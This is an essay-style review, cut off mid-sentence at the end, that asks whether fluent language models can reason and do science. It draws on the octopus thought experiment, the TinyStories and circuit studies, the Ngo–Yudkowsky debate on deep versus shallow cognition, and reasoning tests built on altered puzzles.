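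So fluent models have learned more than Hanson's description suggests, at least about sentences. This doesn't show that they have learned how an economy works. Hanson's exam question tests that better than an essay does, because a model that relies on familiar phrases will get it wrong.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a more radical argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. Text contains only the form, so they argue that a system trained only on text never observes what speakers intend and cannot learn how form relates to it.

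Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing about life on land, but it is brilliant at finding patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place, and it handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a catapult for coconuts, the octopus can send congratulations because B used to respond to good news that way, but it can't build the catapult or report what went wrong. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is. Bender and Koller tried a similar plea for help on GPT-2, and its replies were useless.

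The best reply comes from *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), in which Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that much of a word's meaning is its role among other concepts. A person who understands "prime number" knows how it relates to division, multiplication and the other numbers, but has never seen a prime number. On this view, a model could learn much of meaning from text. Finding out whether it has requires examining how its internal states relate to each other, because knowing that it was trained on text does not settle the question.

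The octopus is also at a greater disadvantage than a language model, because it has overheard two people chatting, while a model has read survival guides, engineering textbooks and many accounts of encounters with bears. Bender and Koller could answer that such a model merely repeats other people's advice and would still fail when asked about a new invention. Whether a model fails to reason about something new in this way must be tested by experiment, since their argument from the definition of meaning cannot settle it. That argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone, so it does not cover an agent that runs programs and learns from the results.

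### How small can a fluent model be?

*TinyStories* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research, examined how small a language model can be and still write fluent English. Models with about 125 million weights, such as the smallest GPT-2, had seldom produced more than a few words of consistent English. Eldan and Li suspected that the cause was the breadth of the training text. A small network that has to learn about tax law, football and chemistry may have little capacity left for telling a story.

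They therefore had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old understands. To vary the stories, they asked for each one to contain a few randomly chosen words, and sometimes a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. They then trained small models on the collection from scratch.

Each model was given the beginning of a story and wrote the rest. GPT-4 then scored the continuation separately for grammar, creativity and consistency with the beginning. Models with fewer than 10 million weights, less than 1/17,000 the size of GPT-3, wrote several paragraphs that mostly made sense and had nearly perfect grammar. So did a model with only one transformer layer.

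Scores for grammar levelled off at a small model size, while scores for consistency and creativity kept improving as the models grew. We would expect this if formal competence is the part of fluency that needs the smallest model, and keeping a story consistent needs a larger one.

*TinyStories* is strong evidence against the claim that fluency guarantees a capacity for scientific reasoning, since nobody would expect fluent models this small to do science. But the models did show some ability to reason, as Eldan and Li noted. In one test story, Lily likes cats and dogs and asks her mother for a dog, but her mother says no. The better models had her ask for a cat instead, which takes a small inference.

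Such a small model could also be fluent only because the subject was so narrow. A model that writes well about Lily's pets would fail at writing a contract or an obituary. Much larger models had already produced the clean, simple training text, and another large model graded the output. The study does not show how small a model could be and still write fluently about nearly everything, as a chatbot does. Fluency of that breadth could well be better evidence of reasoning.

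### What models learn first

Researchers can also look for fluency without reasoning by testing copies of a model saved during its training. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Language to Cognition* with Pythia, a family of models whose developers published such copies. They tested eight model sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points in a training run of about 300 billion tokens. Two sets of tests measured formal competence, mostly by checking whether a model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. Six other sets measured functional competence, with questions about school science, everyday physics and social situations.

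Formal competence levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the training run. Functional competence started growing later and was still growing long afterwards. The three smallest models never did better than chance on many of the functional tests.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, found the same order in OLMo 2, a newer model with 7 billion weights. They also had it continue openings such as "Once upon" and used a second program to judge whether each sentence it wrote was grammatical. Well-formed prose appeared between 5 and 13 billion tokens into a main training run of about 4 trillion. At 13 billion tokens, a third of 1% of the way through, the model wrote grammatical English but had yet to make most of its progress in school mathematics and science.

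Grammar may only seem to come first because the grammar tests are easier. Choosing between two sentences is simpler than solving a word problem, and a model guessing at random gets half the choices right. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier partly addressed this by testing arithmetic in the same form, so the model had to prefer 36 × 41 = 1476 to 36 × 41 = 1486. Arithmetic still did not develop in the same way as grammar. But the model learned one skill outside language, telling balanced brackets from unbalanced ones, before it had mastered English grammar, possibly because neighbouring brackets often revealed the error.

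Reasoning can develop long after grammar. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on false-belief tasks. In a typical false-belief task, someone moves an object while another character is out of the room, and the model has to say where that character will look for it. Performance was erratic, and on questions where the character did hold a false belief, it got worse during training. More training on text prediction therefore does not reliably improve every kind of reasoning.

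These results fit the imaginary case of a network that learns grammar early and reasoning only near the end of training. They make the guarantee claim very hard to defend, but they do not count against the training claim, since most functional scores rose as training continued. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for signs that prediction can improve without reasoning improving in six sizes of Pythia and found none. The larger models tended to be better at both, but six models are too few to establish a link.

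### Separate circuits in one network

A finished model might still use the same machinery for grammar and for reasoning. To find out, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that is enough to perform a task almost as well as the whole. Suppose the task is to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers also run the model on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is", and save the signals that pass between its components. They then run the original sentence again but replace the signals outside the proposed circuit with the saved ones. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit contains what the task needs. The score is called faithfulness:

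F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the performance of the whole model on the original sentence, m_0 its performance on the altered sentence, and m_C the performance when only the circuit carries the original signals. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

Hanna and colleagues applied this method to five models with 2 to 8 billion weights, none of which had been trained to follow instructions. Five of the main tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject or forming the plural of an invented noun. Five were functional, such as recalling a capital city, remembering which object is in which box, or supplying a year after 1842 to complete a sentence about a war that began in 1842. For each task, the researchers took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, these circuits used about 0.7% to 3% of a model's connections.

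Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. For example, two circuits of 100 connections that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. This was also the median overlap between formal and functional circuits, which means the two kinds had little in common. But two formal circuits typically had an overlap of only 0.15, so the models had nothing like the single language network that Fedorenko describes in people. Much of what the circuits did share was a set of general-purpose components spanning all the layers.

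The separation was clearer when the researchers tested each circuit on the other tasks. Formal circuits had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits had 0.14 on other functional tasks. For circuits tested on tasks of the other kind, the medians were 0.01 and 0.05. All these numbers are low, but when the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. Hanna and colleagues concluded that some evidence points to an emerging separation, but only by this second measure. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, also calls the separation partial.

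In a follow-up on arithmetic, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) asked whether circuits differ because the tasks need different abilities or just because they contain different symbols. They tested five models on sums written in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and the same sums in words ("two times one plus three"). The two versions used similar circuits. When a model only had to spell out the sum without calculating it, the circuit was different, although the input was the same. The circuits therefore depended mostly on the ability required rather than the wording.

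Kisako and colleagues also chose two tasks that should have had a lot in common. The model had to identify which part of a sum to calculate first in one task, and how the words of a short sentence group together in the other. Neither task's circuit could perform the other task. The researchers suspect that the models don't work through a sum step by step as a person does, but combine memorised results with rules of thumb. If so, the arithmetic in this study is separate from language but is not a very good example of reasoning. Both circuit studies used tasks that a model can answer with a single token, which excludes most of what scientists or skilled workers would call thinking.

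Small overlap doesn't prove independence either. Kisako and colleagues point out that a few shared connections may contribute a lot to several tasks, which counting connections would miss. Studies that damage models instead of tracing circuits also have mixed results. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, identified the units that responded most to language, much as neuroscientists do with volunteers, and switched them off. Disabling only 1% of a model's units this way disrupted its language. Disabling the units that matched the brain's multiple demand network harmed mathematics in some models but not in others.

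Hanna and colleagues object that this method tends to pick out units with unusually large signals, and that setting those units to zero can wreck a model regardless of their function. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates different kinds of aphasia in models, found specialised circuits for functions such as grammatical fluency, but the resulting impairments were heavily entangled. Engineers therefore cannot yet remove reasoning from a large model without affecting its fluency. The clearest cases of fluent machines that reason poorly are still small models and models at an early stage of training.

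## What did alignment researchers dispute when GPT-3 was new?

GPT-3 was large and had finished training, so its fluency was harder to dismiss. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, were particularly interested in it because many expected an AI that could do original science to be dangerous. Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky had the most direct argument about it in late 2021.

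Ngo and Yudkowsky held their conversation in writing on Discord, a chat service, and the transcript appeared in February 2022 as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts*. Rob Wiblin, introducing Ngo in an interview, said he had studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge before becoming a research engineer. By late 2021 Ngo worked mainly on plans for governing advanced AI. Yudkowsky is a founder of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares, who moderated the conversation with Ngo.

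### What GPT-3 could do

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported OpenAI's own tests of GPT-3. Americans read news articles of about 200 words, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and judged which were which. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When a deliberately bad model replaced GPT-3, participants were right 86% of the time.

GPT-3 also did well on some tests that seem to call for thought. After a few examples, it correctly answered 65% of analogy questions from an old American college entrance exam, while the average applicant answered 57% of them correctly. Given the made-up verb "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence in which people screeg each other. But it multiplied two-digit numbers correctly only 29% of the time, and it could hardly ever restore a word that was spelled backwards.

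OpenAI's researchers also checked whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers to its sums. They searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions, written in two common ways, and found only 17. Many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating badly rather than recalling answers. So the model was doing more than repeating what it had read, but these results didn't show how much more.

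### The village-idiot argument

Ngo had set out his position in a document in September 2021. He began with the record of AI: Go and protein folding, like chess, had fallen to programs far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected this to continue until narrow AI, meaning AI without general intelligence, surpassed people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research. In the later conversation he put the case in three claims:

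1. AIs will be better at scientific research than a "village idiot" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. The village idiot already has the core of general intelligence, which Yudkowsky thinks chimpanzees lack.
3. Village idiots and Einsteins are very similar in how their minds are built, so it would be surprising if the research ability of narrow AI ran out in the small gap between them.

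If all three are true, narrow AI will probably overtake Einstein as well.

Yudkowsky himself introduced the village idiot in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), where he placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a scale of intelligence, with the last two very close together. He wrote that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that any genetic differences between them are like minor adjustments to an engine. Ngo was asking him to accept a consequence of that view.

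The third claim is weaker than it looks, because the picture shows how much two brain designs differ, while the argument depends on how much two people differ in what they can discover. A small difference in design could determine whether someone discovers relativity or nothing at all. Beth Barnes, another researcher, commented on Ngo's document that if people vary at random, the best of a billion will be far better than the average. Ngo replied that members of one species can't differ very much, since they have to be able to interbreed, but Barnes thought that variation in how individuals develop might still be large.

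Yudkowsky partly conceded this point. He now thought the range of intelligence from village idiot to Einstein was a little wider than he used to, because successive versions of DeepMind's Go program had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone.

Yudkowsky also said that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", and that he would not be surprised if science stopped more or less where it is if everyone's IQ were 30 points lower. Ngo found it a suspicious coincidence that people are so close to the minimum. Yudkowsky answered that if less intelligence had been enough, a less intelligent humanity would have invented the internet and would be having this conversation on it. That explanation is reasonable, because a species will start doing science about as soon as its cleverest members can. It would also have let him reject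 the third claim, because if the threshold for science lies within the human range, a machine might well get past the village idiot and stop short of Einstein.

### Where do the limits lie?

Yudkowsky rejected the first claim. He suspected that a system without much general intelligence could not be trained to reach even the level of the village idiot. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

Ngo based his case for the first claim on specialisation. He imagined a species with no more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, and thought it would be superhuman at research. Someone with good instincts for football will beat the mathematician John von Neumann at football, and Ngo saw no reason why instincts for science should be less effective. Yudkowsky found such a species hard to imagine on his view of intelligence.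 But something he wrote in a 2008 essay helps Ngo's case. He said that humans evolved to hunt deer and argue over the meat, and that it is amazing Einstein could do physics with a brain like that, which suggests that a mind designed for physics could do much better.

A system that does research would be hard to train because research provides little feedback, and provides it slowly. By contrast, a chimpanzee that misjudges a branch finds out at once, and its ancestors had millions of years of such feedback. In his document, Ngo likewise expected slow feedback to be a serious obstacle to training AI on long-term goals in the real world.

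Yudkowsky and Ngo first compared GPT-3 with a village idiot, but this caused some confusion because Yudkowsky thought of a village idiot as a damaged general intelligence with parts missing. They switched to a person at the 10th percentile of human intelligence, and Yudkowsky considered GPT-3 far below such a person. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less sure about abstract scientific reasoning, where he thought a well-prompted GPT-3 could say some interesting things.

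But Ngo accepted that someone at the 10th percentile is very unlikely to contribute to scientific progress. This concession matters more than either man suggested. An AI could do better than someone who produces no science either by producing some or by talking about science more convincingly. If Ngo meant the first, his opening claim assumes much of what he had to prove. If he meant the second, the claim was plausible even for GPT-3, but the argument then shows only that narrow AI will one day talk about science better than Einstein did. The whole argument depends on the opening claim, which seems plausible because language models are fluent.

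### "Not Science Yet"

Ngo asked what a person at the 10th percentile could do that GPT-3 could not. Yudkowsky suggested making sense at all, or inventing the handaxe before anyone had seen one. Ngo doubted that such people invent handaxes, and Yudkowsky replied that in that case GPT-3 certainly doesn't.

The dispute rested on a distinction between shallow cognition, which recombines patterns a system has already learned, and deep cognition, which invents new concepts, questions and plans in unfamiliar territory. Yudkowsky thought that AI had learned to do a "subhumanly shallow kind of thinking", and that once a machine can do something at all, it can soon do more of it than the whole human species. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it could say something about nearly every subject. In his view, this breadth was not enough for science because GPT-3 lacked deep cognition.

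His evidence was human "publication factories", in which researchers rearrange scientific sentences into plausible new papers. He thought they produce very little scientific progress, even though there are many of these researchers and they often understand more of what they write than GPT-3 did. He considered GPT-3 "just Not Science Yet" to a much greater extent than they were.

Yudkowsky added that real science passes from mentor to student in a few rare lineages, and that China had spent enormous sums on universities without getting much science because it had few such lineages. He offered no figures for this, and it is the weakest part of the case, but his main point doesn't depend on it. That point extends Hanson's point about babbling to scientific papers. If some skilled people write competent papers that add nothing to knowledge, then writing such papers is poor evidence of an ability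 to do science.

The comparison makes a machine's research harder to test, though. Peer review, in which other scientists judge a paper before it is published, would normally be an obvious test, but Ngo noticed that on Yudkowsky's view a narrow AI might produce well-reviewed papers without doing any science. Yudkowsky then found a news story about three MIT students who had already fooled scientific journals with machine-generated nonsense.

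Ngo tried to make the comparison fairer by giving the person an economics textbook and a month to study it before asking what inflation is. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks. He thought a better match would be someone who had read a thousand arguments about inflation on Reddit and practised writing more of them. He thought such a person, if paid to spend a year on it with an editor, could write better nonsense about economics than GPT-3 without understanding the subject. He also expected that, if paid well enough, many people at the 10th percentile could learn to multiply six-digit numbers on paper, which GPT-3 could not do.

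He was willing to accept that GPT-3 was superhuman at remixing sentences about economics, but he considered that about as relevant to scientific talent as a calculator's perfect arithmetic, "only less so".

Ngo asked what Yudkowsky would say if the remixed sentences became so coherent that a later model could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. He was not claiming that GPT-3 itself could do science. Yudkowsky said he would be impressed only if the model made good points that no professor had ever made, since anyone with an excellent memory and a little talent for paraphrase could repeat points they had read. Ngo replied that it would be very hard to check whether an argument was new, and that most professors of economics might fail the same test.

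### The missing pieces of science

Yudkowsky described science as a combination of some very shallow steps, many of medium depth, and an occasional very deep one, which works only when all the steps are present. Suppose a discovery takes 1,000 steps, ten of them deep. A machine that does only the other 990 perfectly will complete 99% of the steps but make no discoveries. Greater reliability will not help, because it never gets the deep steps right.

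This is a good reason not to treat a machine's total score on separate scientific tasks as progress towards a scientist. But the argument depends on the machine working alone. Ngo had said earlier in the conversation that people would fill in whatever AI could not do, and if a human scientist takes the ten deep steps, the other 990 are well worth automating. Yudkowsky agreed that this would happen but expected only "marginally new things" from it. The argument is much stronger against a machine that does science by itself than against one that helps human scientists.

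Ngo asked which mental steps Yudkowsky thought were necessary to invent nanotechnology, by which they meant machines built on the scale of molecules. Yudkowsky was reluctant to go into detail, since he believed that a correct account would help people build dangerous AI. He did give a short list, which he hoped was too vague to be useful to them:

- throwing away generalisations that had governed one's earlier answers, and even one's earlier questions
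- inventing new ways to represent a question
- working out which questions to ask, and planning how to answer them
- doing all this in unfamiliar fields where training is impossible, because simulating a billion examples would cost too much

Ngo wondered whether this overstated the importance of theory. He noted that people had improved spears and ploughs by tinkering, and he thought the first steam engines might not have needed deep principles either, though he granted that nobody would have found relativity that way. Yudkowsky said that engineers could not make steam engines work until they had the mathematics of heat. Ngo accepted this too easily. Thomas Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. Some important inventions have come before the concepts that explain them, so a machine that could only tinker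 might still invent something.

The same list explains what Yudkowsky said about AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. AlphaFold had solved it. Ngo suggested that this was only a small part of the work of inventing nanotechnology, because AlphaFold could not generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it did not already have such concepts and could not have used them if it did. People had chosen the problem for AlphaFold and would still have to decide how to use the shapes it predicted.

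Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected that engineers would find increasingly clever ways to use narrow systems. For example, if they had too few simulations to train one system, they might train another to help produce them. Yudkowsky answered that this was circular, because without enough examples to train the first system, there would not be enough to train the second. He is right about fields where each example requires a slow and expensive experiment. But in mathematics, a proof checker can score as many attempts as a computer can make, so a system can generate its own examples. Both men suspected that mathematics was shallower than science.

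### Two pictures of discovery

Ngo described two accounts of how discoveries happen. In the first, discovery is a goal-directed search in which a scientist has to choose hypotheses deliberately, plan how to test them, and keep the aim in view. In the second, discovery depends on flashes of insight, which come from trained pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences in the world. If the second account is right, a system like GPT-3 with much better patterns might have the insights without being good at planning.

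Yudkowsky said the first picture is true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who have been looking in the right places, and that even people who search by intuition rely on intuition trained by past success and failure. He compared this to walking, which people do without planning but learned as babies by falling over. The two processes seem unconnected only because we can't see the mechanism that links them, as the hands of a watch would to someone who had never looked inside.

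This is a good account of why insight is not luck, but it supports Ngo's position more than Yudkowsky allowed. If success and failure can train a goal-directed search into an intuition, then a network that learns from success and failure might acquire the intuition too. Pretraining exposes the network only to other people's successes and failures, but reinforcement learning also lets it learn from its own. Ngo made a similar point with an analogy from sport, in which a coach decides what to practise but nearly all the work is the player practising until the movements become intuitive. He accepted that human scientists are closer to the first picture, and suggested that this might be because evolution had barely trained humans for science.

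Yudkowsky also couldn't rule out that a system could be an "incredibly mentally shallow skillful scientist" if it had 10,000 shallow thoughts per minute instead of one deep thought per hour. Nobody had ever been able to buy so much shallow thought, and people were looking for surprising ways to use it. He could imagine reading one day that this had worked, but he would be very surprised. He compared the question to being asked in 2014 to name the next big breakthrough in AI, when most people would have guessed self-driving cars and hardly anyone would have known that Go was the shallower problem.

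### Would depth come gradually?

Ngo thought that shallow and deep cognition lay on a continuous spectrum, from memorising patterns to general intelligence. Like Gwern, he thought that a system which has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them abstractly, and so gradually builds a model of the world. Ngo admitted that he had adopted this view only after seeing the GPT models, and that his earlier view was closer to Yudkowsky's.

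Yudkowsky wrote "Correct" next to the part about abstraction. He objected only to the idea that networks designed like GPT-3 could keep getting deeper until they matched people, who also need far fewer examples. Earlier designs had run into trouble with deeper patterns, and he thought this one might too. In the conversation he called GPT-3 some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, one of its creators, who had made something like an advance prediction of it. But he was not convinced that the same design would match people even with 3 × 10^14 weights, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3. The two men were closer on the training claim than their tone suggests, since both thought that learning to predict patterns produces some abstraction, though they disagreed about how far it goes.

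Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about how humans became so different from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky saw the difference as a precedent for a sudden change in AI. Ngo doubted that the basic workings of the brain had changed much in such a short time. He attributed the difference to bigger brains, a few adaptations that make children attend to language and imitate others, and a rich culture to learn from. Language models have that culture from the start, so he expected no similar leap in machines. His argument is plausible, but it removes only one reason to expect a leap.

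Carl Shulman, another participant in the series, observed in a conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky posted in December 2021 that AIs were mastering a lot of language and mathematics with far less computing power than a human brain. He added that in many fields they had taken decades to reach human ability. He considered this significant evidence that AI would develop more smoothly than modern humans and their culture had.

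Yudkowsky answered with the example of the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't, on a date nobody could have predicted by studying earlier forms of transport. Ajeya Cotra, who studies forecasts of AI, replied that the first flight had made little difference to travel. A graph of height flown would jump in 1903, but a graph of cost per mile would not, and people were working hard only on reducing the cost. In science, whether a machine can invent a concept is more like whether it flies, while its usefulness to working scientists is more like cost per mile. Shulman's evidence supports steady improvement in usefulness. It is much weaker evidence about inventing concepts, because scores in language and mathematics could rise just as smoothly if machines still lacked something essential to science.

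### Could anyone test for depth?

Yudkowsky treated GPT-3 as evidence both that AI was advancing faster than he had expected and that GPT-3's task needed shallower thought than he had expected. He said the same of Go, which many people had believed required deep thought. He accepted that the program AlphaGo probably thought more deeply than the chess computer Deep Blue, but less deeply than had been thought necessary by Douglas Hofstadter, who writes about minds and machines.

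Each of these judgements is reasonable on its own, since a task can turn out to be easier than it looked. But when a machine does something impressive, we can conclude either that the task was shallow or that the machine has become deep, and Yudkowsky used both explanations. When Ngo imagined training a model on scientific papers until it produced credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, Yudkowsky said that success would probably mean the system was no longer shallow. Unless we can measure depth independently of the result, we can't tell from any performance which explanation is right.

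Yudkowsky's list of mental steps comes closest to such a measure. Researchers could check whether a system replaced the question it was given with a better one, or introduced a concept that its training data did not contain, and they could count how many examples it had seen from the field. But the list has no thresholds, and Yudkowsky deliberately left out the details that would have made it more exact. He and Ngo discussed several possible tests and forecasts, but found it difficult to name a result that they would predict differently.

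It is also unclear whether depth is all or nothing. In the last conversation of the series, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah told Yudkowsky that he expected a machine's rules of thumb to become "less and less shallow" gradually, until they produced the kind of planning that worried Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change. A definition that only separates shallow from deep can't help settle this, because it leaves out the cases in between.

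Soares thought that one of the two main disagreements between Ngo and Yudkowsky was whether "deep generality" was a good concept at all. The discussion that closed the series *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* quotes Ngo's view that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had held the debate back. He recommended that people temporarily stop debating Yudkowsky's view and try to work out Yudkowsky's conclusions themselves, in the hope of finding disagreements that were easier to state.

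## Do models still reason when familiar wording stops helping?

In 2020, two critics of GPT-3, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, tested it by writing short scenes that were unlikely to be in its training data and looking at how it continued them. This method needed no theory of deep and shallow thought. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran the tests for them.

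Marcus and Davis's *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) describes short scenes that GPT-3 was given to continue. In one, you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You sniff it, but a bad cold keeps you from smelling anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with stained trousers owns a clean and stylish bathing suit, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear it to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but nothing about juice or courtrooms.

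They also reported that GPT-3 got the juice question right when they asked it to choose between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". This didn't reassure them, because nobody could know in advance which wording would work. Their complaint about reliability is fair, but the first answer is weak evidence that GPT-3 lacked the knowledge. GPT-3 was continuing a story, and when a story mentions a cold, a sniff and a great thirst, something usually goes wrong in it.

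Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, add that even a good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the mistake. They argue that we therefore can't treat a purely pretrained model's output, right or wrong, as the model's best attempt at an answer.

Later models, which companies had trained to answer questions, failed in different ways. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* that GPT-3 largely failed tests about what other people believe, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard ones but can still fail after small changes to the question. A good score on the standard tests is now weak evidence of reasoning, so researchers test models on changed versions.

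### Changing a problem so that memory misleads

Researchers can alter a well-known problem so that the remembered answer is wrong, make a problem harder one step at a time, or write puzzles that are absent from the training data. In each case, accuracy should drop more for a model that recalls answers than for one that works them out.

Arithmetic in base 9 is a simple example. The digits run from 0 to 8, so "10" means nine. To add 27 and 34, we start with 7 + 4, which is eleven, or one nine and two left over. We write 2, carry 1, and get 62. A model that relies on remembered base-10 sums will get 61. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) describes experiments of this kind in which models did better than chance but clearly worse than in base 10. People would probably do worse in base 9 too, so a lower score doesn't by itself show that a model can't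 reason.

They also describe a planning test that involves rearranging stacks of coloured blocks. People found a working plan for 78% of the problems, and GPT-4 for about 36%. When the researchers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes but kept the logic of the problems the same, GPT-4 solved none of them without an example and 2% with one. This is much better evidence of dependence on familiar wording, although the model is from 2023.

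### A Monty Hall problem after the apocalypse

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, altered the famous Monty Hall problem and gave it to models and people. In the original, a car is in one of three boxes and goats are in the other two. You choose box A. The host, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other boxes and show you a goat. He opens C and offers to let you switch to B.

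If the car is in A, the host could have opened B or C, and we assume he picked at random. If it is in B, he had to open C.

| Box with the car | Probability at the start | Probability that he then opens C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 1/2. Dividing each by 1/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B once C is open, so switching gives you a better chance of getting the car.

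In Collins and Thorne's version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. Nothing about the boxes has changed, so A still has the car with probability 1/3 and a goat with probability 2/3. But a car is of little use without petrol, while a goat gives milk and meat. A survivor who wants a goat doubles the chance of getting one by staying with A. (Better still, the survivor could ask for the goat in box C, if the rules allow it.)

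In April 2025, all 20 models on Collins and Thorne's panel advised switching to B. Several answers mentioned the apocalypse, but none took into account that it might make a goat worth more than a car. All ten people whose answers the researchers used considered this, including one who asked for box C.

The comparison behind this striking contrast was not quite even. Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and rejected four, including a bare "yes", which was the models' answer, and a bare "no". They had also explained the original puzzle and its solution to the participants beforehand, which may have led the participants to look for a twist. At least two of the ten people whose replies were kept saw the point of the story but wrongly thought that A and B were equally likely to hold the car. The models got the probabilities right but missed the point. The question also leaves out what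 the contestant wants, so "switch" is correct on the usual assumption. The models failed to notice that this assumption had become doubtful. Scientists need that ability too, but it is different from being able to follow an argument.

Collins and Thorne conclude more broadly that models seem to get cleverer because people keep writing down more answers. In 2023, ChatGPT gave the standard advice even when the doors were made of glass and the contestant could see the car. Later versions got this right, and Collins and Thorne think this is because people had discussed the glass doors online or developers had corrected the answer by hand. They expect models to get the apocalypse version right within a year or two for the same reasons.

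That may well explain some of the improvement. But a later success on the same puzzle would fit their account as well as it fits the view that models had learned to reason better, so success on a published puzzle can't show which is right. They also mention a result that they find puzzling and that their account doesn't easily explain. Collins made up a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly.

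### Is it extrapolation?

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take a more moderate view, which they call context-directed extrapolation. A model extends patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which ones. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12. The most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" is 11, so the model must have picked up from the examples that it should add one to the sum.

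Models can also learn from a few examples to label favourable film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", the reverse of how these words are used in their training data. This counts against the idea that they merely repeat likely phrases. But models get worse at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens when those tokens are rare in the training data, whereas a general procedure for copying should work equally well on any token.

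Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues don't consider this advanced reasoning, because the user's examples supply the generalisation. Their higher standard is the reasoning a linguist uses to work out the parts of speech in an unknown language when nobody has pointed out the pattern. They thought that models, including early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, fell short of this.

Their account fits the failures on altered problems well, but it is hard to say what would refute it, because any success could be an extrapolation from something in a huge, mostly secret body of training text. Yudkowsky's idea of depth had the same weakness. The linguist's task is more useful because it describes something testable.

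### Apple's puzzles

Researchers at Apple tested models on puzzles that they made harder one step at a time. They distrusted ordinary mathematics tests, partly because of the scores on an American school competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions had got into their training data.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles, with a program checking every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other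 two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same base, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, which suggests that their later training had helped. On the hardest puzzles, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote fewer reasoning steps, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm, so that they only had to carry it out, hardly helped.

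Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections:

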